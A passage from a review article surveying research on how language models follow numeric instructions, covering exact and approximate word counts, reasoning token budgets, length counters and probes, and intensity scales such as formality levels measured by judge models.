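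The results depended heavily on how the prompt expressed the number. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" means the same as asking for exactly N words, but it reduced the share of correct answers to 28.9% and raised the average miss to almost three words. Success also varied between positive phrasings. In a comparison of nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" only 36.7%. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the lower success with odd phrasings. Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet the models' success rate was about 12 percentage points lower with that instruction than with the plain one.

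The models did much better when given a range. When Zhan and colleagues asked six of them for 8 to 12 words, 89.4% of answers complied. A miss of one word doesn't matter for most practical purposes, so a success rate of about half on exact counts makes the models look worse than they are.

In *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, five models each wrote about 10,270 stories from prompts that asked for "approximately N words", where N averaged 6,242. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate, with an average error of 16.6%, and 38.4% of its stories were within 10% of the target. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote about half as much as requested, averaging between 2,900 and 3,300 words. That is well above the 1,200 words at which GPT-4o leveled off, though the tasks were different.

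An average length can mislead because long and short misses cancel out, as they did for GPT-5.4. Its stories averaged 6,651 words, only 409 more than requested, but its typical error was 40.2%, the largest of the five models. Fewer than one story in ten came within 10% of its target. We would see this pattern if GPT-5.4 wrote too much for the smaller requests and too little for the larger ones, but *StoryScope* pools all the targets, so it can't confirm this.

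*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) varied the length of the stories it requested and found that most models were reasonably accurate below about 10,000 tokens but fell short beyond that. However, the models it tested include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have tried a range of exact lengths on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or other models of their generation. These newer models may follow long requests much better than the models in LIFEBench did, or their output may also level off, but at a greater length.

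### Requests near the natural length

Every model has a natural length for a given prompt, which is how long its response would be if the prompt contained no number. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* that requesting a word count close to this natural length often changes little.

Researchers used software to make small edits to questions such as "How to cook an omelette?", for example by adding a word count or asking for a brief answer, and checked whether the answer was then shorter than 50 words. They had a language model study thousands of these trials and list the kinds of edits that do and don't work. According to the list for OpenAI's o4-mini, a number near the answer's natural length often has no effect, while one far above or below it does. According to the list for GPT-5, limits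 of 100 or 200 words often fail, and the recommended limit is 50 words or less.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the only measure of success was whether the answer had fewer than 50 words. If GPT-5 was asked for 100 words and wrote exactly 100, the trial counted as a failure. The warning about limits of 100 or 200 may therefore reflect only how the researchers scored the answers. The rule for o4-mini is more specific, but it is also a language model's summary of passes and failures, not a measured response curve.

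Output length may also barely change because it was already close to the requested length. A model that would naturally write 300 words should hardly change its output when asked for 310. But if requests for 280 and 320 words give the same average length, the response curve is flat around the natural length, and resolution is coarse there even if it is fine elsewhere. This would make it hard to adjust an answer that is already nearly the right length. Someone who wanted 10% less text might have to ask for 30% less. Researchers could test for this by measuring the natural length for each prompt, then requesting lengths slightly above and below it, many times each.

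### Token budgets for reasoning

Many models reason in writing before they answer. Users pay for these reasoning tokens, so some prompts include a budget, such as "use less than 50 tokens". A budget is also a length instruction, but it is harder to follow because the model needs a certain amount of reasoning to solve the problem.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, found that a very small token budget can lead to longer output than a larger one. They gave GPT-4o mini an arithmetic problem about how many hours a woman's after-work activities take. It used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. It exceeded both budgets but got the right answer each time.

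Researchers repeatedly halved a model's token budget to find the one that used the fewest tokens and still worked. Token use fell at first, then began to rise once the budget became too small, an effect they call token elasticity. They saw it in both GPT-4o mini and Yi-Lightning on a random selection of college mathematics problems. Their explanation is that a model that can't meet the budget stops following it and goes back to reasoning at length.

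If this holds on average, it is a clear violation of order, since a smaller budget produces a longer output. But Han and colleagues illustrate it with individual problems and don't report an average response curve. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The budgets at which it occurs are also extreme, since nobody could write out five steps of arithmetic in 10 tokens. More reasonable budgets were useful. When a model first estimated a suitable budget for each problem and then received that budget in the prompt, token use fell by 67% on average, while accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

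In more recent work, the problem is instead that budgets have too little effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), published in November, gave two Qwen3 models budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens for grade-school math problems. With a budget of 256, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on average, 69% too many. With 1,024, it used 735, which is within the budget. But a budget four times as large increased token use by only 70%, and both figures moved toward a length that seemed to depend on the problem. Each extra token in the budget added about 0.4 tokens to the output, nearly the same as for the imaginary Model B, which got the order right but responded too weakly.

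Accuracy was the same at every budget, so the model didn't need a larger one, and its low token count at 1,024 is reasonable. The overshoot at 256 is harder to justify, unless the model couldn't have solved the problems with fewer tokens. This experiment doesn't show whether newer models still have token elasticity, because a budget of 256 is much larger than the tiny budgets that caused it.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), also from November, similarly found that in programming tasks, a token budget in the prompt influences the length of the reasoning but doesn't reliably limit it. Software enforced the budget more reliably by counting the tokens and inserting the marker that ends the reasoning when the budget ran out, but this method doesn't require the model to understand the number. Most models' accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning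 and then leveled off, so stopping early often reduced accuracy only slightly.

Some services let programmers set a reasoning budget as an option outside the prompt, but this number may have little effect on how many tokens the model uses. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens from several models. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 tokens at all three, because each number translated into the same effort level. DeepSeek's R1 and a Qwen3 model averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting, including zero, and 79% of R1's responses went over the ceiling when it was set to 1,024. The researchers therefore based their analysis on the tokens each model used rather than the number requested.

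## Why models miss a requested length

A model that writes 400 words when asked for 500 could have gone wrong in at least three ways. It may have misread the target, for example by taking "500 words" to mean any medium-sized essay. It may have planned too little material, such as four points when the request needed five. Or it may have lost count while writing and stopped as if it had reached 500. The finished text looks the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have tested planning and counting separately, given models an outside counter, and looked for signs of length in their hidden states.

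### Planning and counting

Planning seems to be the smallest source of error. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B for outlines that gave each part of an answer a word count, then compared the total with the target. Llama's totals matched almost exactly, and across the four models, planning errors were smaller than any other kind the researchers measured. Writing from such an outline brought the final text closer to the requested length in every model except GPT-4o mini. But this is a lenient test of planning, because an outline that adds up to 500 words only helps if the model also has some idea of how long a 120-word part should be.

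Yuan and colleagues tested counting by having the models copy out a text and insert a running total after every word or every few words. Errors were larger when the totals were further apart and when the models had to give the length of the whole text in one go. The researchers attribute the largest share of the length error to counting, followed by mistakes about what counts as one word. However, they calculated these shares by measuring each kind of error on its own and dividing the total length error in the same proportions. This assumes the errors add up, but some may cancel out.

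Models have since become better at counting, at least over short stretches. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, report that eleven models from 2024 and 2025 gave the correct length of ten-word sentences less than 20% of the time on average. Their question asked for the number of "tokens", which a model could reasonably take to mean pieces of words. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the newer Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20. The version with 2 billion parameters was right 78% of the time, the 4B version 96%, and the 9B version 100%.

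Reasoning at length doesn't necessarily help with harder counts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined what models wrote while counting long sequences. Many of them copied out the sequence and numbered its items, but the copy no longer matched the original. In 96 cases the numbering ran past the true end, and in 125 it stopped at a round number.

### Do models know how long their own texts are?

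*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, from January 2026, tested how well models count the tokens in their own writing. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to summarize US government reports in a randomly chosen number of tokens between 100 and 400. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how many tokens it contained. They could then compare the target error with the estimation error, the distance between the model's estimate and the real length.

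Both errors grew with length. Within the Qwen3 family, models that estimated length more accurately also followed the requested length more closely. Llama estimated words better than tokens, and it also followed requests in words better. In a larger test on the same kind of reports, Llama missed token targets by an average of 109 tokens and word targets by an average of 33 words.

This is what we would expect if models miss the target because they lose count, but it is only a correlation. Longer texts leave room for larger errors of every kind. Models may also estimate the length of a finished summary differently from how they keep track while writing. A more direct test is to give the model the count and see how much the error shrinks.

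### A counter at the end of each sentence

The same researchers did this with a feedback method that works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the target and explains that a tool will report how much the model has written.
2. The model writes until the end of a sentence, where software pauses it.
3. The software counts the output so far and inserts a short tag with the total, for example 137 tokens used.
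4. The model continues with the tag in view, and the cycle repeats until it ends the text.

The software never tells the model to stop. It supplies only the count, and the model has to decide what to do with it. These are the results for targets between 100 and 400 tokens:

| Model and task | Mean error, no counter | Mean error, counter | Within 10 tokens, no counter | Within 10 tokens, counter |
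|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, government reports | 52.0 | 22.8 | 15% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 78.9 | 22.8 | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, government reports | 108.7 | 33.9 | 6% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 97.6 | 36.9 | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, government reports | 58.2 | 61.3 | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 80.5 | 93.4 | 8% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, general questions | 59.8 | 61.0 | 9% | 37% |

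In the first four rows, the counter removed between 56% and 71% of the error. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable with this method, because the count arrives only between sentences and 23 tokens is about the length of a sentence.

In the last three rows, the mean error rose even though many more texts came within 10 tokens of the target, so the counter must have made some of the other texts miss by much more. On the general questions, Qwen3-8B's average quality score also fell, from 7.8 to 6.8, and the researchers noticed that aiming for the target sometimes made the model's answers worse.

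A worked example in the prompt fixed most of this. With both the example and the counter, Qwen3-4B's error on the reports fell to 26 tokens. Qwen3-8B's error on the general questions fell to 10 tokens, and its quality score recovered. With the example alone, Qwen3-4B's error on the reports was 59 tokens, so for that task the smaller model needed both the count and a demonstration of how to use it.

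The researchers also trained the models to follow length requests. Training needs responses that match their requests, and the models seldom produced any, so the researchers changed the requests to fit the responses. If a prompt asked for 300 words and the model wrote 240, the training example would ask for about 240. They shifted each new token or word target by a random amount, up to 10 tokens or 5 words, and used the exact count for sentences.

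Training on these relabelled examples reduced Qwen3-8B's error on general questions from 60 to 24 tokens without a counter, and to 16 with one. The counter also cut the training needed to reach a given accuracy by at least three quarters. But without the counter, the share of answers with exactly the right number of sentences fell from 49% to 19% after training on the relabelled examples.

### What hidden states can show

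Researchers have also used probes to look for length in the hidden states, but as with numbers, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A steering test, like the edits to birth years, goes further by changing the hidden states to see whether the output gets longer or shorter. Even if it does, the model may not normally control length that way.

Neither test shows that a requested number determined the length, because length also depends on other things, such as difficulty. A hard math problem takes more steps to solve than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict a long answer even if the prompt doesn't specify a length.

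Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had written so far in a short summary (*Length Representations in Large Language Models*). Probes on the second layer of Llama 2 models had an R² of up to 0.99. But they scored at least 0.95 even when the prompt gave no length, so the information they found looks more like a count of the tokens already written than a target length.

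The researchers then multiplied the values most closely related to length by different factors. Multiplying by −10 lengthened one 7-word summary to 19 words, and multiplying by 10 shortened it to 6. The multiplication had little effect in newer models such as Llama 3, which have a different attention design, unless the researchers first trained the models on the task.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, looked in models' hidden states for the number of tokens still to come. On grade-school math problems, their probe of Llama 3.1 8B was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the same number and 44 for estimating the total at the end of the prompt and then counting down. The probe was more accurate than the countdown, so the hidden states seem to contain an estimate that changes as the model writes.

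Reasoning models often write "Wait" before correcting themselves. In Qwen3-4B, the probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average at this word, while at comparable points elsewhere it fell by 0.7. The model may be revising its estimate because it has more work to do, or the probe may have learned only that a lot of text tends to follow "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues point out that their test can't separate these explanations.

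They also steered Llama along the probe's direction. At one later layer, this changed the average answer from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, with the lengths following the order of the steering strengths. Steering at two earlier layers gave erratic results. The researchers didn't try random directions, so other directions might have had a similar effect. The math problems also requested no particular length, so these experiments don't show how a model responds to a control value.

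### Probes before and after training

The prompts did request lengths in an experiment by Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, a training method that combines two exercises. In one, the model writes to a requested length and receives a reward that shrinks as it misses by more:

reward = max(0, 1 − |words written − words requested| / words requested)

One training exercise rewards the model for writing close to the requested length, so 250 words for a request of 300 earns a reward of 0.83. The other gives the model its own text again and trains it to state the word count. Using both raised Qwen2.5 7B's LIFEBench score from 54 to 81, compared with 71 for the reward alone.

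Training only on the counting exercise hardly changed how well the models followed length requests. Qwen2.5 3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. But when the researchers then added the reward, models that had practiced counting scored about 4 points higher on average than models trained on the reward alone. Counting apparently helps only once a model has learned to act on the count.

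Zhang, Du and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B to predict the actual length of each response. At the first word of the response, the predictions were nearly useless in the early layers and improved sharply around layer 10. At the last word, they were already good in layer 2. After LARFT training, the probes predicted length better at both points, which the researchers interpret as better planning and better awareness of length.

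The result for the first word has a simpler explanation. The prompt contained the requested number, and the model's hidden states probably encoded it even before training. Training made the output follow that number more closely. A probe that picked up only the requested number would therefore predict the actual length better after training, even if training didn't change how the model planned.

### Changing the target inside the model

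Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the target inside the model without changing the rest of the prompt. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

When the model began its 8-word and 12-word sentences with the same seven words, the researchers let it write those seven words for the 12-word request. They then replaced the hidden state of the token "-word" in the prompt with the one from the 8-word request. This made the model much more likely to write "telescope" next, ending the sentence at eight words. The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18.

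The researchers found three attention heads in layer 18 that read the target from this token. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The combined output of these three grows as the sentence approaches the requested length. They are also active near the end of DNA sequences and table cells, where the model has to infer the length from earlier examples. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) had described a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks characters to decide where to break a line.

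So in at least one model, the requested number controls where a sentence ends, but the output is precise only for short sentences. Llama was almost always exact for targets below 11 words, but at 24 words its median error was close to 4 words. The experiment doesn't show whether anything similar operates at 300 words, where a model would have to keep track of length across many sentences.

### Writing the count into the text

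A model can keep count in its own output instead of relying on outside software. Xie and Lee tested a prompt that tells the model to write a number before every word, counting down from the target to 0. A three-word sentence would come out as "3 Snow 2 fell 1 overnight 0". The model writes the words and numbers in one pass, and software removes the numbers afterwards.

For English texts between 1 and 1,000 words, the markers raised the share of GPT-4.1's responses with the exact length from 1.9% to 94.2%, and its average miss fell from 129 words to 2. The share with the exact length rose from 0.7% to 86.8% for DeepSeek V3 and from 0.6% to 72.1% for Qwen3-8B.

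The method did less well on more practical requests. On a set of questions with required lengths, GPT-4.1's exact matches rose from 9.7% to 74.9% according to the results table, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 96.3%. The quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model wrote an ordinary draft first and then a version with markers, the quality score rose to 5.33, with 66.9% exact matches.

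Some models handled the markers badly. On the random texts, o4-mini's average miss grew from 34 words to 347, apparently because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. When Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B keep its own running count, the length error was between 16% and 35%, depending on how often it wrote a marker. When software supplied the markers, the error was between about 1.5% and 5.5%. The format also mattered in a test with Llama 3.1 8B, where markers showing the number of words written gave an error of 18% and markers showing the number remaining gave 28%.

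### Did the models only lack a gauge?

Counters often remove most of the error, so the models may have understood the target all along and only lacked an accurate count of what they had written. The sentence-end counter gives this idea some support. With a target of 300, the count might go from 287 to 311 without ever reaching 300. To stop in the right place, a model then has to compare the sizes of the two numbers, at least roughly, because it can't rely on finding a match.

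The countdown markers are weaker evidence. A model can copy "300" from the prompt, continue a familiar sequence down to 0 and stop, without representing 300 words as longer than 200.

Even the sentence-end counter doesn't show that the model understood the target without it. Suppose a model treats 300 tokens as about two short paragraphs, which is too little. With a counter, it can keep writing until the total approaches 300, despite its poor sense of length. The counter would remove the error even though losing count didn't cause it.

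On the biographies, a single example in the prompt, without a counter, reduced Qwen3-8B's error from 79 tokens to 28 and Qwen3-4B's from 80 to 25. An example doesn't help a model track how much it has written, so most of that error probably came from a poor idea of how long the text should be, though the models may also have just imitated the example's length. On the government reports, examples alone didn't help either model, while the counter more than halved Qwen3-8B's error. The same model can evidently miss the target for different reasons on different tasks.

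GPT-4o leveled off at about 1,200 words whether the request was for 2,048 words or 8,192. Losing count also doesn't explain this, because the output should still have grown with the request, however inaccurately. The ceiling suggests that the model plans too little or tends to end its texts by a certain point. Countdown markers don't always overcome this. GPT-4o mini followed them well at short lengths, but its length score fell almost to zero at 8,192 words.

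The counter and marker experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't explain why Claude Opus 5 exceeded a 3,000-word limit in 27 of 30 briefs. A simple first check is to ask the model how long each brief is. If it estimates 2,900 words for a brief of 3,700, it has probably lost count, and a counter should help. If it correctly answers 3,700, the more likely problem is that the limit had too little influence on the writing.

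## Intensity scales such as formality 7 out of 10

Formality has no unit, so software can't count it the way it counts words. Someone has to decide how to measure formality, which texts mark the ends of the scale, and how far apart the levels are. Even the top of the scale is unclear. For their 2024 test of smooth control, Zhou and colleagues collected twenty phrases for degrees of formality, from "extremely disrespectful" through "formal" and "ceremonial" to "regal", "divine" and "transcendent". A job applicant who asks for a cover letter at 10 out of 10 presumably wants something like "very formal", which is only the eleventh phrase on that list.

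Formality has no unit, so researchers rely on people or on a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Comparing is easier than scoring, since most people could say which of two emails is more formal but few could say whether an email is a 6 or a 7. But comparisons give only an order, and working out how far apart the outputs are takes further assumptions.

### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

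Zhou and colleagues got distances from the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players. Each text has a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines how likely the judge is to pick one text over the other:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means A wins 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The researchers used ten levels, from 0 to 9, and five attributes: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other four, GPT-4 read pairs of answers and picked the one that was angrier, happier, more formal or easier to understand.

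On the anger scale, the lowest level had an average Elo rating of 860, and a typical text was "Let's work on this issue together". The highest level averaged 2,134, and a typical text was "I won't tolerate this madness!" Neighboring levels were about 140 points apart, so GPT-4 should pick the angrier of two typical neighbors about 69% of the time. Comparing the calmest texts with the angriest reveals little about how far apart they are, because the result is nearly certain. The researchers therefore rated a library of 300 texts first, then compared each new text with library texts of similar rating. When people made the same kind of comparison, their choices closely matched the probabilities predicted by the Elo ratings.

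With these ratings, two steps are equal if the judge detects them equally often. This definition is workable, but it may not match everyone's idea of equal differences in anger. A single exclamation mark could make two texts easy to tell apart without making one much angrier.

With ratings available, it's possible to measure target error. Zhou and colleagues chose a lowest and a highest rating for each attribute and spaced the targets evenly between them:

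target for level c = lowest + (c / 9) × (highest − lowest)

The error is the distance between this target and the average rating of the texts written for that level, averaged over all ten levels. If the range were 860 to 2,134, the target for level 3 would be 1,285. Texts that averaged 1,425 would be off by 140 points, or one level. Uneven steps increase this error even when the order is perfect.

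However, the researchers didn't put the level's number in the prompt. They asked for a paragraph in a tone or style such as "slightly upset" or "very formal", and searched twenty phrases for the ten that worked best with each model. The best phrases differed widely between models. For a formality of 3, the best phrase was "highly inappropriate" with GPT-4 and "neutral" with Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 apparently stayed fairly polite even when told not to. Sometimes even the order of the phrases differed between models.

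The table shows the formality error for three ways of choosing the phrases, where 0 would be perfect:

| Source of the ten phrases | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for this model | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| Chosen for the other models | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Fixed list, from "extremely not" to "extremely" | 1.75 | 2.30 |

These models are old now, but newer ones probably have the same problem. A phrase that produces the right level in one model can produce a very different level in another, and the only way to find out is to measure.

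### One number, then two

With bare numbers, the prompt writer doesn't have to choose a phrase for each level, but the model has to infer what each level means. Labroo and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with prompts that requested a quality at a level such as "1/4" and explained only that 0 means none of it and 4 means the maximum. The six qualities were humor, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality. Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B each argued for a claim, continued a story and wrote a description from a few pieces of data, with 75 items per task.

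For each item, a model wrote five texts, one for each level. GPT-4.1 compared every pair twice, once in each order, because judge models can favor a text for its position. Qwen 72B had shown this bias when it ranked all five humor texts at once, putting the text it read first in last place 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Counting the wins gives a ranking, and Spearman's rank correlation compares that ranking with the requested order:

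ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of texts, 5, and d is the difference between a text's position in the requested order and in the judge's ranking. If the judge's ranking swaps two neighboring texts but otherwise matches the requested order, d is 1 for those two texts and ρ is 0.9. An average of 0.9 therefore corresponds to about one such swap per item.

When the prompt set only one quality, 31 of the 54 averages were above 0.9, and Gemma's formality in stories reached 1.00. Clarity was the main exception, with averages in arguments of 0.65 for Qwen, 0.52 for Gemma and −0.02 for Llama. Llama's scores had a standard deviation of 0.52 across the 75 claims. Ordering five texts at random would give an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the requested level had no visible effect on the order of Llama's arguments. One possible reason is that developers train models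 to write clearly, so Llama wrote five equally clear arguments whatever the number was.

The researchers then set two qualities in the same prompt. They paired humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, because people can tell the members of each pair apart and might want to adjust them separately. These are the average correlations for stories, first with one quality alone and then with the other member of the pair at a random level:

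| Quality | Llama, alone | Llama, paired | Gemma, alone | Gemma, paired | Qwen, alone | Qwen, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Clarity | 0.45 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Politeness | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Formality | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
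| Assertiveness | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Every correlation fell, only partly because the second level was random. When all five stories had the same level of persuasiveness, Llama's correlation for humor was still only 0.36, so just having a second number in the prompt seems to have weakened the effect of the first.

The title *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* describes Llama better than Qwen, which kept most of its control. Some of the loss may be unavoidable. For example, very polite text often hedges, which can make it less clear. The judge's reliability is also uncertain because the human check was small. Three people reviewed 18 of its rankings, and their agreement came to 14 points out of 18, with half a point for partial agreement.

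### The right order with uneven steps

A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between outputs. For example, the sample outputs that Labroo and colleagues print include five arguments for stronger online privacy, evidently at humor levels 0 to 4. Level 0 is completely serious. Level 1 has jokes about a neon sign, nightclub bouncers and keeping secrets in a kindergarten, and level 2 opens with the same neon-sign joke. The text changes far more from level 0 to 1 than from 1 to 2, but the correlation would be 1 if the judge ranked the five in the requested order.

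To measure the size of the steps, the judge has to score each text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B this way in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*. They added instructions such as "formality: 2/7" to 100 writing requests from real users, varied the number from 1 to 7, and had GPT-5 mini rate each text on the same scale. Then they fitted a straight line to the ratings. A slope of 1 would mean that asking for one more level raises the rating by one level.

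The average slope was 0.32, so going from 1 to 7 raised the rating by only about 2 points out of a possible 6. The imaginary Model B had the same weak response, and its rank correlation was still perfect.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, could also have flattened the line by seldom giving a 1 or a 7, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. But it found a slope of 0.61 when the researchers controlled Qwen3-8B by a different method. This method compares how likely each next token is with and without a phrase such as "formal" in the prompt, then multiplies the difference by a number the user sets with a slider. The model's output can therefore vary more in intensity than it did with digits, so at least part of the weak response comes from how the model interprets the digits.

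These results aren't directly comparable with those of Labroo and colleagues, because the models and tasks differed and some prompts set several qualities at once. Cheng and colleagues also put numeric formality levels in their prompts, but measured the output with a trained scorer instead of a judge model.

### Describing the levels in words

One response to the vagueness of digits is to tell the model what each level means. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, did this for sixteen personality traits in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their prompts set a trait to a level from 1 to 5 and listed adjectives for all five levels. For warmth, level 1 was "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", level 3 was "friendly, attentive, genuinely supportive", and level 5 was "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The researchers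 added the adjectives to give the model more meaning to work with than a digit provides and to keep the interpretation of each level stable.

The researchers tested levels 1, 3 and 5. Compared with the models' scores when no trait was set, level 1 lowered the trait, level 3 left it close to where it was, and level 5 raised it. An older method, which switches a trait on but has no levels, gave much less consistent results. But they didn't try digits without adjectives, so we can't tell how much the adjectives contributed.

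If a prompt describes each level with its own adjectives, the model can use the number just to look up the right description, like the imaginary model with five memorized styles. The descriptions may well give a user better control, but following them doesn't show that the model treats 4 as more than 3. A request for 3.5 would be more informative, because the prompt has no adjectives for it.

Models may not order intensity words as expected either. In May 2026, Tabach tested the reverse mapping, from words to percentages, in Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten words produced only five different medians, and the median for "slightly" (50%) was higher than the median for "moderately" (45%). Tabach suggests that the model may have read "moderately" as advice to keep the change moderate.

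Near-synonyms can also have different effects. "Drastically" and "dramatically" both led to 70% when the prompt gave no starting point. But when the current share was 89%, "drastically" nearly always raised it a little, while "dramatically" led to no change in 29 of 30 runs.

The experiment didn't test people, who might also disagree about these words. It also didn't include a prompt that simply asked for more, so 50% may be the model's usual answer to any request for an increase. Still, "moderately", "considerably" and "substantially" may not produce three evenly spaced levels, or even three levels in that order, when used to describe points on a ten-point scale.

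Another way to give the digits a fixed meaning is to train a model on responses labelled with scores.

### Copying a number and writing to it

Claude Haiku 4.5 set the percentage correctly whenever Tabach requested an exact figure, but it only had to copy the figure into a tool call, a structured command that a model sends to other software. Copying a meaningless code such as "QX7" would be no harder.

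To write at formality 7, a model has to form some idea of what a 7 looks like for the kind of text requested, choose a greeting, vocabulary and sentence structure to match, and keep to that level until the end. The digit 7 never has to appear in the output, so a model could copy numbers perfectly and still write the same email at formality 3 and formality 7.

Many experiments fall between these two cases, including the one on personality. After setting warmth to level 5, Chittem and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire rather than a writing task. It had questions like "How often do you cheer people up?", with answers from 1 for "never" to 5 for "all the time". A model could do well by repeating the 5 from earlier in the prompt. The smooth rise from level 1 to level 5 may therefore be partly copying, and the researchers warn that answers to a questionnaire may not reflect behavior.

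Copying doesn't explain everything Chittem and colleagues found, because related traits changed too. For example, raising warmth lowered distrust and reserve, and raising emotional stability lowered anxiety. They take this as a sign that the models have learned how human personality traits go together. But their prompt also told the model that the adjustment might affect other traits, so it's hard to know how much those traits would have changed without the hint.

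### Changes that nobody requested

People probably expect a warmer personality to be less distrustful. In writing, such links can be unwelcome. For example, someone who wants a more demanding text for advanced readers may not want it to become more formal as well.

Chang and colleagues measured such side effects when models rewrote existing texts. In their space of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scored from 0 to 1, a request is an arrow from the source text to a target, and the actual rewrite gives a second arrow. Comparing the two gives an error in size and a side effect:

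size error = shortfall or excess along the requested direction / length of the requested change

side effect = sideways part of the actual change / length of the actual change

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7 without changing its formality. If the rewrite scores 0.6 on both, difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so the size error is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The unrequested change in formality is 0.3 and the length of the overall change is about 0.42, so the side effect is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71, which means formality changed as much as difficulty did.

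The prompts contained no digits. They used "slightly" for small changes, "much" for large ones and no modifier for those in between. The researchers grouped the measured changes into matching bands so that a model wouldn't lose points for interpreting "slightly" differently. The main test had 2,048 combinations of source text and target.

Larger models made changes closer to the right size. The median size error was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. But the side effect hardly improved. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models, had a median side effect of 0.718. The GPT, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models showed the same pattern.

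This figure overstates how much the models changed qualities the user hadn't mentioned. Most requests in the main test involved three of the four qualities. If the user asked for a longer and more formal text, and the model made it much longer but not more formal, part of the error would count as sideways even though the user had requested both changes. The clearest evidence of unrequested changes comes from requests to change reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made these texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too.

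Harder texts are often more formal in ordinary writing, so the model may have learned to link difficulty and formality from its training data. The two can still be separated, because the difficulty measure depends on word and sentence length, while the formality measure depends on parts of speech. The link caused problems when users wanted the two to change in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 70B had a median overall error of 0.535 in those cases, compared with 0.404 when both were supposed to change in the same direction.

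Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better, but each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for landing close to the target. The average size error fell from 0.986 to 0.294, while the side effect rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model had few side effects partly because it changed so little. It returned the source text unaltered in 13% of cases, but no longer did so after training. Training also nearly removed the gap in side effects between requests that followed the usual link and requests that broke it, even though the model was trained on only one quality at a time.

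### Steering from the inside

If prompts control a quality only weakly, or change other qualities along with it, editing the model's hidden states might work better. This technique, called activation steering, works like the edits to birth years, but adds a multiple of a direction that corresponds to a quality such as enthusiasm. The multiple is a real quantity that a user could increase smoothly, and the model would not have to interpret any digits.

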